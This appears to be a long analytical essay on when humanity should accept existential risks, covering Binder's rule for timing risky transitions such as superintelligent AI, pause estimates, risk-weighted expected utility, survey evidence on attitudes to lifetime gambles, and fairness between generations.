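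Very slow growth can have the same result as no growth. With the simulation's inputs, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. If technology grew in proportion to the fourth power, it would increase 10,000-fold between the tenth year and the hundredth, but the planner would still make the world safer too slowly to keep the total hazard finite.

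The online essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* points out that halting technology also wouldn't keep the rest of society as it is. So the hazard could rise even if nobody invented anything new. The essay treats the choice as a trade-off between the risks of stopping and the risks of continuing, and accepts that either could be greater.

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one commenter argued that stagnation might be better if the risk ahead is much higher than today's. If continuing would add 2 to the cumulative hazard over the next few centuries, with safety afterwards, humanity would have a 14% chance of getting through. If it stagnated at a hazard of 0.1% a year, it would be more likely to survive to almost any date in the next 2,000 years than if it continued.

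After that, the odds of survival would be better if humanity had continued. Stopping gives an expected future of 1,000 years, and continuing gives a longer one if humanity could expect more than about 7,400 years of safety after getting through the dangerous period. Stagnation could therefore be the better choice for someone who gives little weight to anything beyond the next two millennia, but a poor one for someone who values the distant future as much as the near future.

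A temporary halt lowers the chance of survival much less than a permanent one. Aschenbrenner warned in the 2020 draft that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. But in the later simulation, a 50-year halt at today's hazard would add 0.05 to the cumulative hazard and lower the chance of surviving indefinitely from 65% to about 62%. The halt would improve the odds only if it reduced the cumulative hazard after development resumes by more than 0.05.

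## When is it better to wait until the danger has been reduced?

It is better to wait for as long as protective work raises the chance of survival faster than the dangers of waiting lower it. The main argument against taking a large risk early is that people who wait can study the risk, reduce it or decide not to take it at all. The ten-century example leaves this out because its risks do not depend on what people do in the meantime.

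### Postponing a danger and dividing it

People can avoid a 30% risk in the first century either by postponing the whole danger to a later century or by dividing it into small risks spread over all ten, as in the even profile. Neither option changes humanity's chance of surviving the millennium unless people use the extra time to prepare.

Suppose each century of preparation lowers the hazard from this danger by a tenth, while the nine 1% risks stay as they are. Facing the whole danger in the first century still gives a 64% chance of survival. Spreading it equally over ten centuries gives 72%. Postponing all of it to the tenth century gives 80%, because by then preparation has reduced the 30% risk to about 13%. Spreading the danger is worse than postponing all of it because people face the early parts before they have had much time to prepare.

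Facing a danger in small amounts may teach people things they could not learn otherwise. In this example, though, that experience would have to speed up preparation from 10% per century to about 25% for dividing the danger to be as good as postponing it. Some dangers, such as the risk of a surgical operation, can also be postponed but not divided.

### Binder's rule

While people wait, other dangers continue. Bostrom cites Binder's (2021) minimal model of this trade-off. The model concerns superintelligent AI but applies to any risky transition that would leave humanity safe afterwards.

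Let b be the background hazard and p(t) the chance that a transition made at time t succeeds. If it fails, humanity dies out. The overall chance of reaching safety is the chance of surviving until t multiplied by the chance of success:

W(t) = S(t) p(t)

During a short further wait, p rises at the rate p′ and S shrinks at the rate bS, so

dW/dt = S(t) [p′(t) − b p(t)]

This is positive as long as p′/p, the proportional gain in the chance of a safe transition, is greater than b, the background hazard. People should therefore wait while it is greater and go ahead when the two are equal.

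Now suppose the transition risk, r = 1 − p, falls exponentially at a rate k. Then p′ = kr, and the two sides balance when kr = b(1 − r). The risk at which to go ahead is

r* = b/(b + k)

If b is 0.1% a year and k is 10% a year, this threshold is about 1%. A risk that starts at 20% takes about 30 years to fall to that level. Humanity then has a 97% chance of surviving the wait and a 99% chance of surviving the transition, or about 96% overall, compared with 80% if it makes the transition immediately.

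| Background hazard (b) | Yearly fall in transition risk (k) | Go ahead at a risk of | Wait, starting from 20% | Overall chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 79 years | 84% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | none | 80% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of b to k. The starting risk affects how long to wait, but often not by much. With the inputs in the top row, starting from 30% instead of 20% adds four years, and the overall chance is still about 96%.

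If the background hazard never falls towards zero, waiting for ever means certain extinction, so even a very dangerous transition is eventually worth attempting. If a transition with an 80% chance of success is available today, people should not wait so long that their chance of surviving the wait is below 80%. Their chance falls to 80% after about 220 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year, and after about 22 years at 1%.

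The rule compares each moment only with the next, so it can mislead when progress is uneven. Suppose preparation will achieve nothing for ten years and then quickly cut the risk from 20% to 5%. Someone who looked only at the present rate of progress would go ahead immediately and have an 80% chance of survival, compared with 94% if they waited for the breakthrough.

### Why some actors go sooner

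Different actors can apply the same rule to the same technology and reach different answers. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put the yearly risk of its own destruction at 1%, even if the yearly risk of human extinction is 0.1%. If k is 10%, this government would go ahead once the transition risk fell to 9%, whereas waiting until it fell to 1% would be best for humanity. Humanity's overall chance of survival would then be about 90% instead of 96%.

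In such a situation, a partial improvement in safety can lower humanity's chance of survival. Suppose the government expects the tension to last, but it eases after five years. If the transition risk started at 20%, it is still 12% when the tension eases, so the government has not yet gone ahead. It can then wait until the risk is 1%, and humanity keeps its 96% chance of survival. If an early breakthrough had cut the risk to 8%, the government would have gone ahead at once, leaving humanity with a 92% chance.

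### An estimate for AI

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligent AI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. He compared this reduction with the state risks from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage, which total about 0.003% a year on Ord's estimates. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

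Other new technologies matter more, since Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other man-made risks combine to about 8% this century. A superintelligent AI that shared human goals might help people manage these risks, so facing AI first could mean facing one danger instead of several. But it would leave less time for safety research. McAleese concluded that the better order depends on how large the other risks are and whether they are rising.

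McAleese compared the 8% for other risks with Ord's estimate of 10% for AI, but Binder's rule requires comparing yearly changes. Spread over a century, the 8% adds about 0.09% a year, less than a tenth of the risk that a year of safety research removes. When the chance of success is 50%, raising it by one percentage point is a proportional gain of 2%. On his assumptions, the other risks would therefore have to reach about 2% a year before proceeding immediately was better than waiting a little longer. McAleese's numbers support a delay of several decades more strongly than his conclusion does.

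The steady gain of one point a year is the weakest part of the estimate. McAleese chose it as a compromise between diminishing returns, which would slow progress, and a growing number of researchers doing more relevant work, which would speed it up. He also assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove all other existential risks. If it removed only half of them, a delay would add half as much avoidable risk, and the case for waiting would be stronger.

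### When the danger builds up gradually

A dangerous transition may take months or years instead of happening all at once. Gan adapts the rule to this case. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, m the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w the hazard of standing still for a month. A short delay lowers the total risk if

mA > w

In the AI scenario with a 75% risk of catastrophe, A is about 1.39 at the start, m is 0.086 and w is 0.0024. A month's delay at that point reduces the cumulative hazard by about 0.117. By month 16 of the 18, a delay does more harm than good, because the AI is already dangerous to operate and most of the hazard that new knowledge could have reduced has passed. This calculation assumes that development resumes on the same path after the delay.

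A later pause would give researchers more advanced systems to study. Gan tests whether this makes waiting worthwhile, using a 12-month pause in which the developer moves computing power from capability research to safety research. Under the scenario's standard assumptions, pausing at the beginning is best and cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If safety research triples in productivity as AI advances, and half of what researchers learn at the start becomes useless by the end, the best time to pause is about month nine. Pausing then leaves a risk of 27%, three points lower than pausing immediately. Either change alone makes almost no difference.

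### Learning before committing

Waiting can help even if it makes nothing safer, because people may learn which option is safer. Suppose there are two designs for a dangerous technology, one with a 5% risk of extinction and the other with a 55% risk, but nobody knows which is which. Choosing one now gives a 70% chance of survival. If ten years of testing would identify the safer design, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, waiting raises the chance of survival to 94%.

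Testing is useful here only because they can act on what they learn. If political pressure had already settled the choice of design, the ten years of testing would have added 1% of risk with no benefit. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and waiting has it because going ahead cannot be undone.

In Bostrom's model of safety testing, the risk from a new AI system is initially equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, with an average of 50%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. Leaving aside the effect of the safety work itself, passing one test would lower the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and failing one would raise it to about 80%.

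Under the best plan in this model, the launch date depends on the test results. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and continues working on it if it keeps failing. Such tests are good at exposing terrible systems but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, so they would be of little help to someone waiting for the risk to fall to Binder's 1%.

### What equal totals can hide

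An estimate of total risk may already account for people's efforts to reduce it. McAleese points out that Ord assumed humanity would work seriously on the problem when he estimated a 10% risk from AI, and that the risk would probably be far higher otherwise.

A forecast of a 30% risk in the tenth century is ambiguous in the same way. It might describe the danger that remains after nine centuries of preparation, in which case subtracting the benefits of preparation would count them twice. Or it might describe what would happen if people were no better prepared than they are today, in which case the actual risk is lower than 30%. To compare an early risk fairly with a late one, we need to know how much preparation is already included in each estimate.

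Two equal risk estimates that both include the response can still describe very different situations. A 30% risk might be a danger that nobody can avoid, or it might be a 60% danger that people have an even chance of recognising in time and avoiding altogether. Better warning could greatly reduce the second risk but would not reduce the first, so people have much more to gain from waiting and learning when they face the second.

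### When to do the protective work

How much a delay achieves depends on what people do with the time. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord explains why an hour of work can be worth far more at one date than at another.

People are "nearsighted" about distant dangers. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may later find that the main danger came from something else, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done decades in advance could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

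Other work, such as correcting a mistaken strategy, training people or improving an organisation, is more valuable early because the benefits then last longer. An hour spent recruiting others could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research must also start early because each stage depends on the one before, though Ord was least sure how much this matters. He therefore recommended building up general resources first and leaving most work on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that shows which risks are real or that attracts more researchers.

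*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives more weight to specific work now, because nobody knows when a danger will arrive. Many people will have a chance to work on a danger that comes late, but only those alive today can prepare for one that comes soon. If each extra hour achieves less than the one before, an hour spent on a neglected early danger may do more good than an hour spent on a later one, even if the early danger is unlikely.

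He compared work on AI arriving within 20 years with work on AI arriving in the following five decades, using estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the middle of their estimates, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, but present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and the late problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an extra hour on the early problem was worth about three times as much as an extra hour on the late one. In a second model, where work attracts more work, an extra hour on the late problem was worth about 1.5 times as much as one on the early problem.

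In the first model, the lowest estimates together give a ratio of 0.12, and the highest give about 150. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later paper, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, argues that donors should probably be spending more now.

Cotton-Barratt's argument is a reason to prepare for dangers that might come early, but not to make them come sooner. Early dangers need the extra work because people have little time to prepare for them.

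His model also suggests an alternative to exponential progress. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he expects each doubling of the total work to add about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Suppose ten years of steady work have brought the chance of a safe transition to 80%, and each doubling adds five points. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 66 more years, for an overall chance of 89%. With a hazard of 1% a year, it is best to make the transition immediately. Under exponential progress, the best waits were 30 years at the lower hazard and eight at the higher, so the case for waiting depends heavily on how quickly the returns to safety work diminish.

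### How waiting can go wrong

Safety work may stall until the dangerous system exists. Bostrom expects only moderate progress on AI safety while researchers have to rely on theory and weaker systems. Once the real system exists, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps another year of fast progress, and then a slowdown. He therefore often favours developing the system quickly and pausing just before using it widely, rather than pausing early, although his calculations count only the interests of people already alive.

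The background hazard may also rise. Bostrom suggests that AI systems slightly less capable than superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the risk of a major war. If the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and the background hazard will jump from 0.1% to 1% a year after ten years, the best time to go ahead is just before the jump, when the transition risk is about 7%. The overall chance of survival is then 92%, compared with 96% if the background hazard had stayed low.

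People may waste the delay or make the danger worse. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, they may refuse a later one that would have helped. Development may move to less careful countries or secret military programmes. Computing power may keep accumulating during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast when it ends. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more groups build such systems, including some that could not afford safety teams. If nine-tenths of the time is wasted, k falls from 10% to 1% a year, and the best overall chance drops from 96% to 84%. If the delay makes the transition more dangerous and nothing later reverses this, it is better to go at once.

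Competition can also limit how long anyone can wait. In Gan's scenario, the leading developer can fall at most a year behind its original schedule before a rival catches up. That leaves 30 months to make the final system safe enough to meet a fixed limit on monthly risk. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the developer can't do this in time, however it divides its computing power.

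Finally, people may find it easier to concentrate their efforts on a short danger. They might accept emergency spending and strict controls for a few decades, but not for the thousand years over which an even profile spreads the risk. If such an effort halved the hazard from the 30% danger in the ten-century example, the chance of surviving the millennium would rise from 64% to 76%.

But a short danger can also come late. If people postponed the same danger to the tenth century, lowered its hazard by a tenth each century and then halved the remaining hazard with an emergency effort, the chance would be 85%. The possibility of a concentrated effort favours an early date only if people today are much more willing or able to make that effort than their descendants would be.

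## How should aversion to gambles affect the choice?

When two futures have the same average length, people who dislike gambles should prefer moderate risk throughout, and people who like them should prefer high risk now and low risk later. The strength of this effect depends on why someone dislikes the gamble. Even someone with a fairly strong aversion could reasonably accept a 30% risk in the first century if doing so permanently lowered the later risk from 4.4% to 1% per century.

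### Two futures of the same average length

By the break-even formula, humanity's future lasts about the same time on average, roughly 22 centuries, whether the risk of extinction is 78% in the first century and 1% in every later one, or 4.4% in every century. But the likely outcomes are very different in the two cases.

| | 78%, then 1% | 4.4% throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Expected centuries | 22.0 | 21.7 |
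| Chance of surviving 1 century | 22% | 96% |
| Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 20% | 64% |
| Chance of surviving 43 centuries | 14% | 14% |
| Chance of surviving 100 centuries | 8% | 1% |
| Chance of surviving 300 centuries | 1% | 1 in 730,000 |
| Standard deviation, in centuries | 62 | 22 |

If humanity survives the first century under the front-loaded profile, its total lifespan averages 100 centuries. Under the even profile, it has about a 50% chance of lasting 15 centuries and almost no chance of lasting 300.

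In the ten-century example, the even profile's survival curve was never below the front-loaded profile's, so attitudes to gambles made no difference. Here the curves cross after about 43 centuries. Compared with the even profile, the front-loaded one makes very short and very long futures more likely and those in between less likely. The average length of the future is the same under both profiles only when the first-century risk is 78.3%, in which case economists call the change from even to front-loaded a mean-preserving spread.

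A standard result about such spreads implies that the even profile is better if each extra century adds less value than the one before, because the centuries lost in the short futures are then worth more than those gained in the long ones. If each extra century adds more value than the one before, the front-loaded profile is better.

### When each extra century adds less

In the first account of risk attitudes, a person dislikes gambles over how long the future lasts because each extra year adds less value than the one before. A graph of value against length is then concave (it bends downwards).

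Economists' usual models of how people save and spend over a lifetime assume that people are neutral about risks to the length of their lives, as Bommier (2006) shows in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*. He drops this assumption and finds that aversion to such risks can itself explain why people give less weight to later years. To a first approximation, a constant degree of aversion leads to discounting at a constant rate. Bommier and Villeneuve (2004), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, report that a model with this kind of aversion fits the available data better.

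If each century humanity completes adds 1% less value than the one before, the even profile is worth as much as a guaranteed 19.6 centuries, and the front-loaded profile as much as a guaranteed 11.7. The ranking reverses if each century instead adds 0.5% more than the one before. The front-loaded profile is then worth about 44 times as much as the first century, and the even profile about 24 times as much.

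The next table gives the highest first-century risk that someone should accept in return for a risk of 1% per century afterwards, when the alternative is 4.4% per century forever.

| Each extra century adds | Highest acceptable first-century risk |
|---|---|
| The same as the one before | 78% |
| 1% less | 64% |
| 5% less | 38% |
| 10% less | 25% |

A 30% risk is acceptable if the amount each century adds falls by less than about 8% per century. At an 8% decline, the tenth century from now adds about half as much as the first.

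This has the same mathematical form as discounting, but the justification is different. Someone who rejects pure time preference, as Ord does, could still think that a hundredth century adds less to a history that already contains ninety-nine. Bommier (2007) finds that a model with time preference and a model with aversion to lifetime risk can predict the same behaviour under one pattern of mortality, yet give radically different predictions when mortality changes. Moving from one risk profile to the other is a change in mortality, so we cannot choose between the models by observing how people save under today's death rates.

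The highest acceptable first-century risk also depends on whether past centuries count. If the value of a future is the logarithm of one plus the number of centuries humanity completes from now on, the limit is 36%. If value is instead the logarithm of humanity's whole lifespan, including the roughly 3,000 centuries people have already existed, the limit is almost 78%. This is because a hundred more centuries would lengthen the total by only about 3%, and the logarithm is nearly a straight line over that range. Someone who appeals to the diminishing value of a long history therefore has to justify counting only from today.

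### When bad outcomes get extra weight

A person can also dislike gambles while valuing every century equally. Pettigrew (2022) gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. She would see more new species on average at the second reserve (50), but choosing the first seems perfectly rational.

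The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for this choice. In ordinary expected utility, each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. In Buchak's theory, its weight also depends on how it ranks among the other possible outcomes:

REU = Σ [r(p(≥x)) − r(p(>x))] u(x)

Here u(x) is the value of outcome x, p(≥x) is the probability of getting something at least as good, and p(>x) is the probability of getting something better. The function r describes the person's attitude to risk and rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely good outcomes count for much less, and bad outcomes count for more.

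If every century has the same value, the formula applies r to the chance of surviving each number of centuries and adds up the results. With r(p) = p², a 96% chance of completing the first century counts as 91%, and a 22% chance counts as 5%. The even profile is then worth 10.6 centuries and the front-loaded one 2.4. For someone who likes gambles, with r(p) = √p, the figures are 44 and 94.

With r(p) = p², the highest acceptable first-century risk falls from 78% to 54%. A 30% risk remains acceptable until the exponent reaches about 4.5. Someone that cautious would give up a 50% chance of 100 centuries for a guarantee of about four.

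### Could risk aversion favour extinction?

Pettigrew argues that Buchak's theory can lead to a much more disturbing conclusion. He imagines four ways the future could turn out and a donor who can give to either a "Happy Future Fund", which makes extinction slightly less likely, or a "Quiet End Foundation", which makes a painless extinction slightly more likely.

| Outcome | Value | Probability without a donation |
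|---|---|---|
| A billion years of very happy lives | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| A billion years of misery | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

One unit is a year of life at an extraordinary level of happiness. A donation changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 (the figure in the paper's text is one in ten thousand, but its formulas use the smaller one). The other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion. On ordinary expected value, the Happy Future Fund is far ahead, adding about a billion units, because the very happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one.

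If r(p) = p^k and k is 1.5 or more, the ranking reverses and the Quiet End Foundation comes out best. When k is 1.5, the weight of the miserable future rises only from 1 in 10 million to about 1.5 in 10 million. Most of the reversal comes from the very happy future, whose weight drops from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million. The argument therefore depends at least as much on how little a cautious person should care about a tiny chance of an enormous good as on any special concern about misery.

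The ranking also depends on the inputs. At an exponent of 1.5, Pettigrew finds that it changes back if art, knowledge or other goods make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. At 1.6, the Quiet End Foundation still ranks first even when those goods make that future eight times as valuable. Pettigrew is agnostic about the conclusion, but many readers will take it as a reason to reject one of the premises.

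The argument only works if some possible future is worse than extinction. If no century can have negative value, a better chance of survival is an improvement under any r. Suppose there is some chance that every century will be exactly as bad as it would otherwise have been good. With r(p) = p², the front-loaded profile is worse than immediate extinction if that chance is above 5%, and the even profile is worse if it is above 17%. Without risk aversion, both thresholds are 50%. So a risk-averse person who takes the possibility of permanent misery seriously has more reason to avoid the front-loaded gamble than the even one, but may find neither worth taking.

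Pettigrew then extends his conclusion to people who are not cautious themselves. In his example, a climber is leading a roped party towards a dangerous stretch and can't consult the others. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that people who might harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious of those others. Buchak's view is stronger. As Mogensen (2024) explains, she thinks choices made for other people should be highly risk-avoidant by default, especially those that mainly affect future people.

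In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (The Monist, 2024), Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply to Pettigrew by questioning whether other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. A simpler explanation of the climbing case is that the leader has a duty not to expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. That duty also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile procedure on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

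Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also construct two policies that have the same chances of giving a large benefit to one person, a small benefit to another, and so on. The policies differ only in who gets which benefit. Two people with risk attitudes that Buchak's theory permits would both prefer the first policy, yet an impartial official has no reason to choose it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the best way to resolve this conflict is to deny that people's preferences about risk show what is good for them.

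Today's choices also affect who will exist and what those people will be like. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who could have a child in their turbulent twenties or their stable thirties. The earlier child would have equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The later child would be sure of a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. Either way, the parent will have made the wrong choice by the standards of the child they actually have. The people of the fiftieth century would likewise differ between the two risk profiles, so we can't use their attitudes to choose between the profiles.

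Even someone who is highly risk-averse need not work towards extinction. Whatever one's attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from a miserable future to a good one is better than shifting it to extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that nobody could bring about extinction by voluntary means, since everyone would have to stop having children. Violent means such as war would also make a long miserable future more likely. I see no gap in this reply when the choice is between practical projects, but it doesn't show that a cautious person should value the status quo above painless extinction.

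Their last objection concerns waiting. Suppose there is a 30% chance that civilisations on both Earth and a nearby planet will end in dystopia, and a 70% chance that both will become utopias. With r(p) = p², this gamble isn't worth taking on either planet. Humanity could end itself now, or wait for a 50% chance of developing the means to prevent the gamble on the other planet too. Buchak's formula gives −15.5 for waiting and −2 for ending humanity now, even though waiting looks like the cautious choice. This is because waiting adds a middling outcome, in which both planets are empty, that takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Under this theory, aversion to gambles can therefore make keeping an option open look bad, even when the option would be useful.

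### Finding out early

Some people may care when they learn the outcome of a gamble, as well as what the outcome is. The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus modelled this preference in 1978. *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) illustrates it with a coin toss that fixes a person's consumption at a high or low level from the second period onwards. The person can't use the result to plan, but may still care whether the toss takes place in the first period or the second.

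In the standard model it doesn't. In the version that Epstein and colleagues examine, the value of the future at time t is

U_t = [(1 − β)c_t^ρ + β(E[U_{t+1}^α])^(ρ/α)]^(1/ρ)

where c is consumption, β the weight on the future and E the average over possible outcomes. A lower α means more aversion to risk, and a lower ρ means more dislike of consumption that varies over time. The person prefers an early toss whenever α is below ρ, which means that they mind risk more than they mind variation over time.

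Under the front-loaded profile, the first century resolves 44% of the variance in how long humanity will last, compared with 4.4% under the even profile. A preference for early knowledge therefore favours front-loading. But the front-loaded profile starts with about eight times as much variance as the even one, and after the first century it still has, on average, more than four times as much. In 78% of cases, humanity also goes extinct during that century, so nobody benefits from the knowledge.

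Epstein and colleagues also calculate how much learning early would be worth in models that economists use to explain share prices. With typical settings, a person would give up 24% to 31% of lifetime consumption to learn everything next month, and 48% to 57% to remove the risk altogether. Early knowledge therefore makes up for only part of the loss from facing a gamble. The high risk aversion that creates the preference for early knowledge also counts against the front-loaded profile, because its outcomes are more widely spread.

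They find even the 24% implausible, since the person can do nothing with the information. Relief from anxiety can't explain that figure in these models, because an anxious person would become more willing to accept a gamble as its outcome drew nearer, and the models rule out such changes of mind. Many people also choose not to learn the results of tests for serious diseases.

The preference about timing may partly be a side effect of the mathematics. According to Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019), in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, no existing model combines consistent planning, indifference to when people learn outcomes, and separate attitudes to time and risk. Economists who want consistent planning and separate attitudes therefore have to accept some preference about when people learn outcomes. A preference that comes from this limitation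 is a weak reason to accept a greater risk of extinction.

### What people choose about their own deaths

Patients sometimes face a similar choice between an immediate danger and a lasting one. Lung-cancer surgery carries a risk of death during the operation but gives better odds of long survival than radiotherapy. In 1978, McNeil and colleagues studied how 14 lung-cancer patients felt about gambles over periods of up to 25 years. Hammitt and Tunçel (2015) report in *Preferences for Life-Expectancy Gains* that 12 were averse to risk throughout, while the other two liked risk over the first few years and disliked it over longer periods. Radiotherapy fitted many of the patients' preferences better, even though surgery offered a longer average life and a better chance of surviving five years.

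How researchers describe the odds also affects the answer. In a 1982 study, McNeil and colleagues asked doctors, graduate students and patients with other illnesses to imagine they had lung cancer. Of every 100 people who had surgery, 10 would die during treatment and 34 would be alive after five years, while with radiotherapy none would die during treatment but only 22 would be alive after five. Among those told how many people would live, 18% chose radiotherapy, compared with 44% of those told how many would die. "A 78% risk of extinction this century" and "seven times the chance of lasting ten thousand years" both describe the front-loaded profile, but people would probably react differently to them.

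Larger surveys have asked healthy people when they would like a reduction in their risk of death. Nielsen, Chilton and colleagues (2010), in *How would you like your gain in life expectancy to be provided?*, compared three ways of raising life expectancy by the same amount. One reduces the risk for the next decade only, another subtracts a constant amount from the risk in every decade, and a third cuts the risk in every decade by the same percentage. The third helps most in old age, when the risk is highest, and it leaves the age at death most uncertain. A person who dislikes gambles over length of life should therefore rank the next-decade reduction first and the percentage cut last, while a person who likes such gambles should do the opposite.

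Hammitt and Tunçel repeated the comparison in France and later in the United States. In the US study, *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy* (2023), they also asked what people would pay. The table shows, for each attitude, the share of people whose answers all fitted it.

| Survey | Gain in average life | Averse | Neutral | Seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 129 people in Newcastle, aged about 40 | About 6 months | 22% | 6% | 23% |
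| More than 1,000 people in France | About 1 month | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| About 1,000 people in the United States | 7 to 28 days | 12% | 13% | 20% |

About half the people in each survey fitted none of the three patterns. At least 85% of people in each survey ranked the options consistently, so the variety of answers reflects disagreement between people rather than random responses. Pettigrew expects future populations to be cautious because most people today are averse to risk, but these surveys give little support to the claim that most people are averse to gambles over length of life. Hammitt and Tunçel point out that it is reasonable to assume people dislike risks to their wealth, but that there is no such presumption about risks to how long they live.

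Larger gambles seem to make people more cautious. In a 2015 survey that Hammitt and Tunçel describe, Delprat and colleagues asked more than 1,400 Americans to choose between dying at 80 for certain and an equal chance of dying at 70 or 90. Of the respondents, 38% were averse to the gamble and 35% were in favour. When the ages were 65 and 95, 59% were averse and 19% were in favour. The possible outcomes under the two risk profiles are even further apart.

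But some patients like a small chance of a long life. Reed and colleagues (2021) asked 200 cancer patients to choose between two years of life for certain and a gamble with the same average, which gave a 10% chance of ten years and a 90% chance of 1.1 years. Of these patients, 51% preferred the gamble and 36% preferred the certain two years. The front-loaded profile also combines a likely bad outcome with an unlikely very good one. However, the patients risked less than half of a short remaining life, whereas humanity would be risking almost everything it could expect under the even profile.

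### Where a species differs from a person

People often have personal reasons to dislike gambles over how long they live. Hammitt and Tunçel mention that someone may expect later years to be worth less because their health will decline. People may also worry about outliving their savings. Humanity does not age in this way, and its later centuries could be healthier and richer than the present. If so, each additional century would add more value than the last, which would count in favor of the front-loaded profile because it has a greater chance of a very long future.

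A person who lives to 90 may reasonably feel that the last ten years add less than the first ten did, because they have already had so many. But the people of the hundredth century will not have lived through the previous ninety-nine. If the value of the future lies in the lives it contains, it is hard to see why theirs should add less because many people came before them. The idea that each extra century adds less value makes more sense for things that belong to humanity as a whole, such as its art and knowledge, if later discoveries matter less than earlier ones.

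In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. On this view, if the species lasts another century, those reasons move to a later generation, whereas a person who gains ten years keeps many of the same projects. The species' total lifespan would then matter less than what its end would interrupt, which neither the surveys nor the average of 22 centuries measures.

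## Who bears the risk, and is that fair?

In the ten-century example, people in the first century face a 30% risk of extinction under the front-loaded profile and a 4.4% risk under the even one. The even profile seems fairer because every generation faces the same danger, though an early generation may have been able to end that danger and chosen to pass it on. The comparison changes again if only people alive today count and a risky step could greatly lengthen their lives.

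### Equal risk for every generation

Moving from the even profile to the front-loaded one adds about 26 percentage points to the first century's risk and takes 3.4 points off the risk in each of the next nine. The reductions add up to slightly more than the increase, but people in the first century bear a much higher risk so that people in each later century can face a slightly lower one.

*Egalitarianism across generations* says that few philosophers have written about equality between generations that never overlap. Most discuss other principles, which give different answers about risk. Maximin, which makes the worst-off as well off as possible, favours the even profile because its highest risk is 4.4%, compared with 30% for the front-loaded profile. This holds even if the first century's sacrifice would make every later century perfectly safe. A sufficiency principle requires only that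 everyone have enough, so if having enough means facing a risk of at most 5%, only the even profile satisfies it.

Simon Caney's rule is that a generation should not pass on less than it received. If safety is part of what generations pass on, both profiles satisfy the rule. Axel Gosseries thinks that when later generations are better off, earlier ones have typically passed on too much and should have spent more on their own worst-off members. By that standard, a century that accepts a 30% risk so that later centuries face only 1% may be passing on too much.

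We also have to decide what should be equal across generations. The even profile gives each generation the same risk once it exists, but a generation exists only if humanity survives until then. If we compare each generation's chance of both existing and living out its century, the front-loaded profile is more equal. That chance falls from 70% for the first century to 64% for the tenth, compared with 96% to 64% under the even profile. But the front-loaded profile is more equal only because it makes the first nine centuries worse off and none better off. Philosophers call this "levelling down", and many consider it an objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

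In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond argued that if only one of two people can have a benefit, tossing a coin is fairer than giving it to one of them outright, although one person goes without either way. If people could postpone the 30% danger, they could likewise draw lots to decide which century faces it. Before the draw, the first century's risk would be 3.9%, and humanity would still have a 64% chance of surviving the millennium. After the draw, one century would still face a 30% risk, and unless that was the first century, its people would have had no say in the draw.

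Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that equalising risks can make large disasters more likely. Suppose one person faces a 20% risk of death and another faces none. If each faces an independent 10% risk instead, the expected number of deaths is the same, but there is now a 1% chance that both die. Equalising extinction risk between generations doesn't create this problem, because only one generation can be the last.

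Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 for judging risky policies by how unequal the final outcomes are, rather than how unequal people's chances are. This standard gives little reason to prefer either profile, because both have a 36% chance that one generation dies early and the generations before it, if any, do not.

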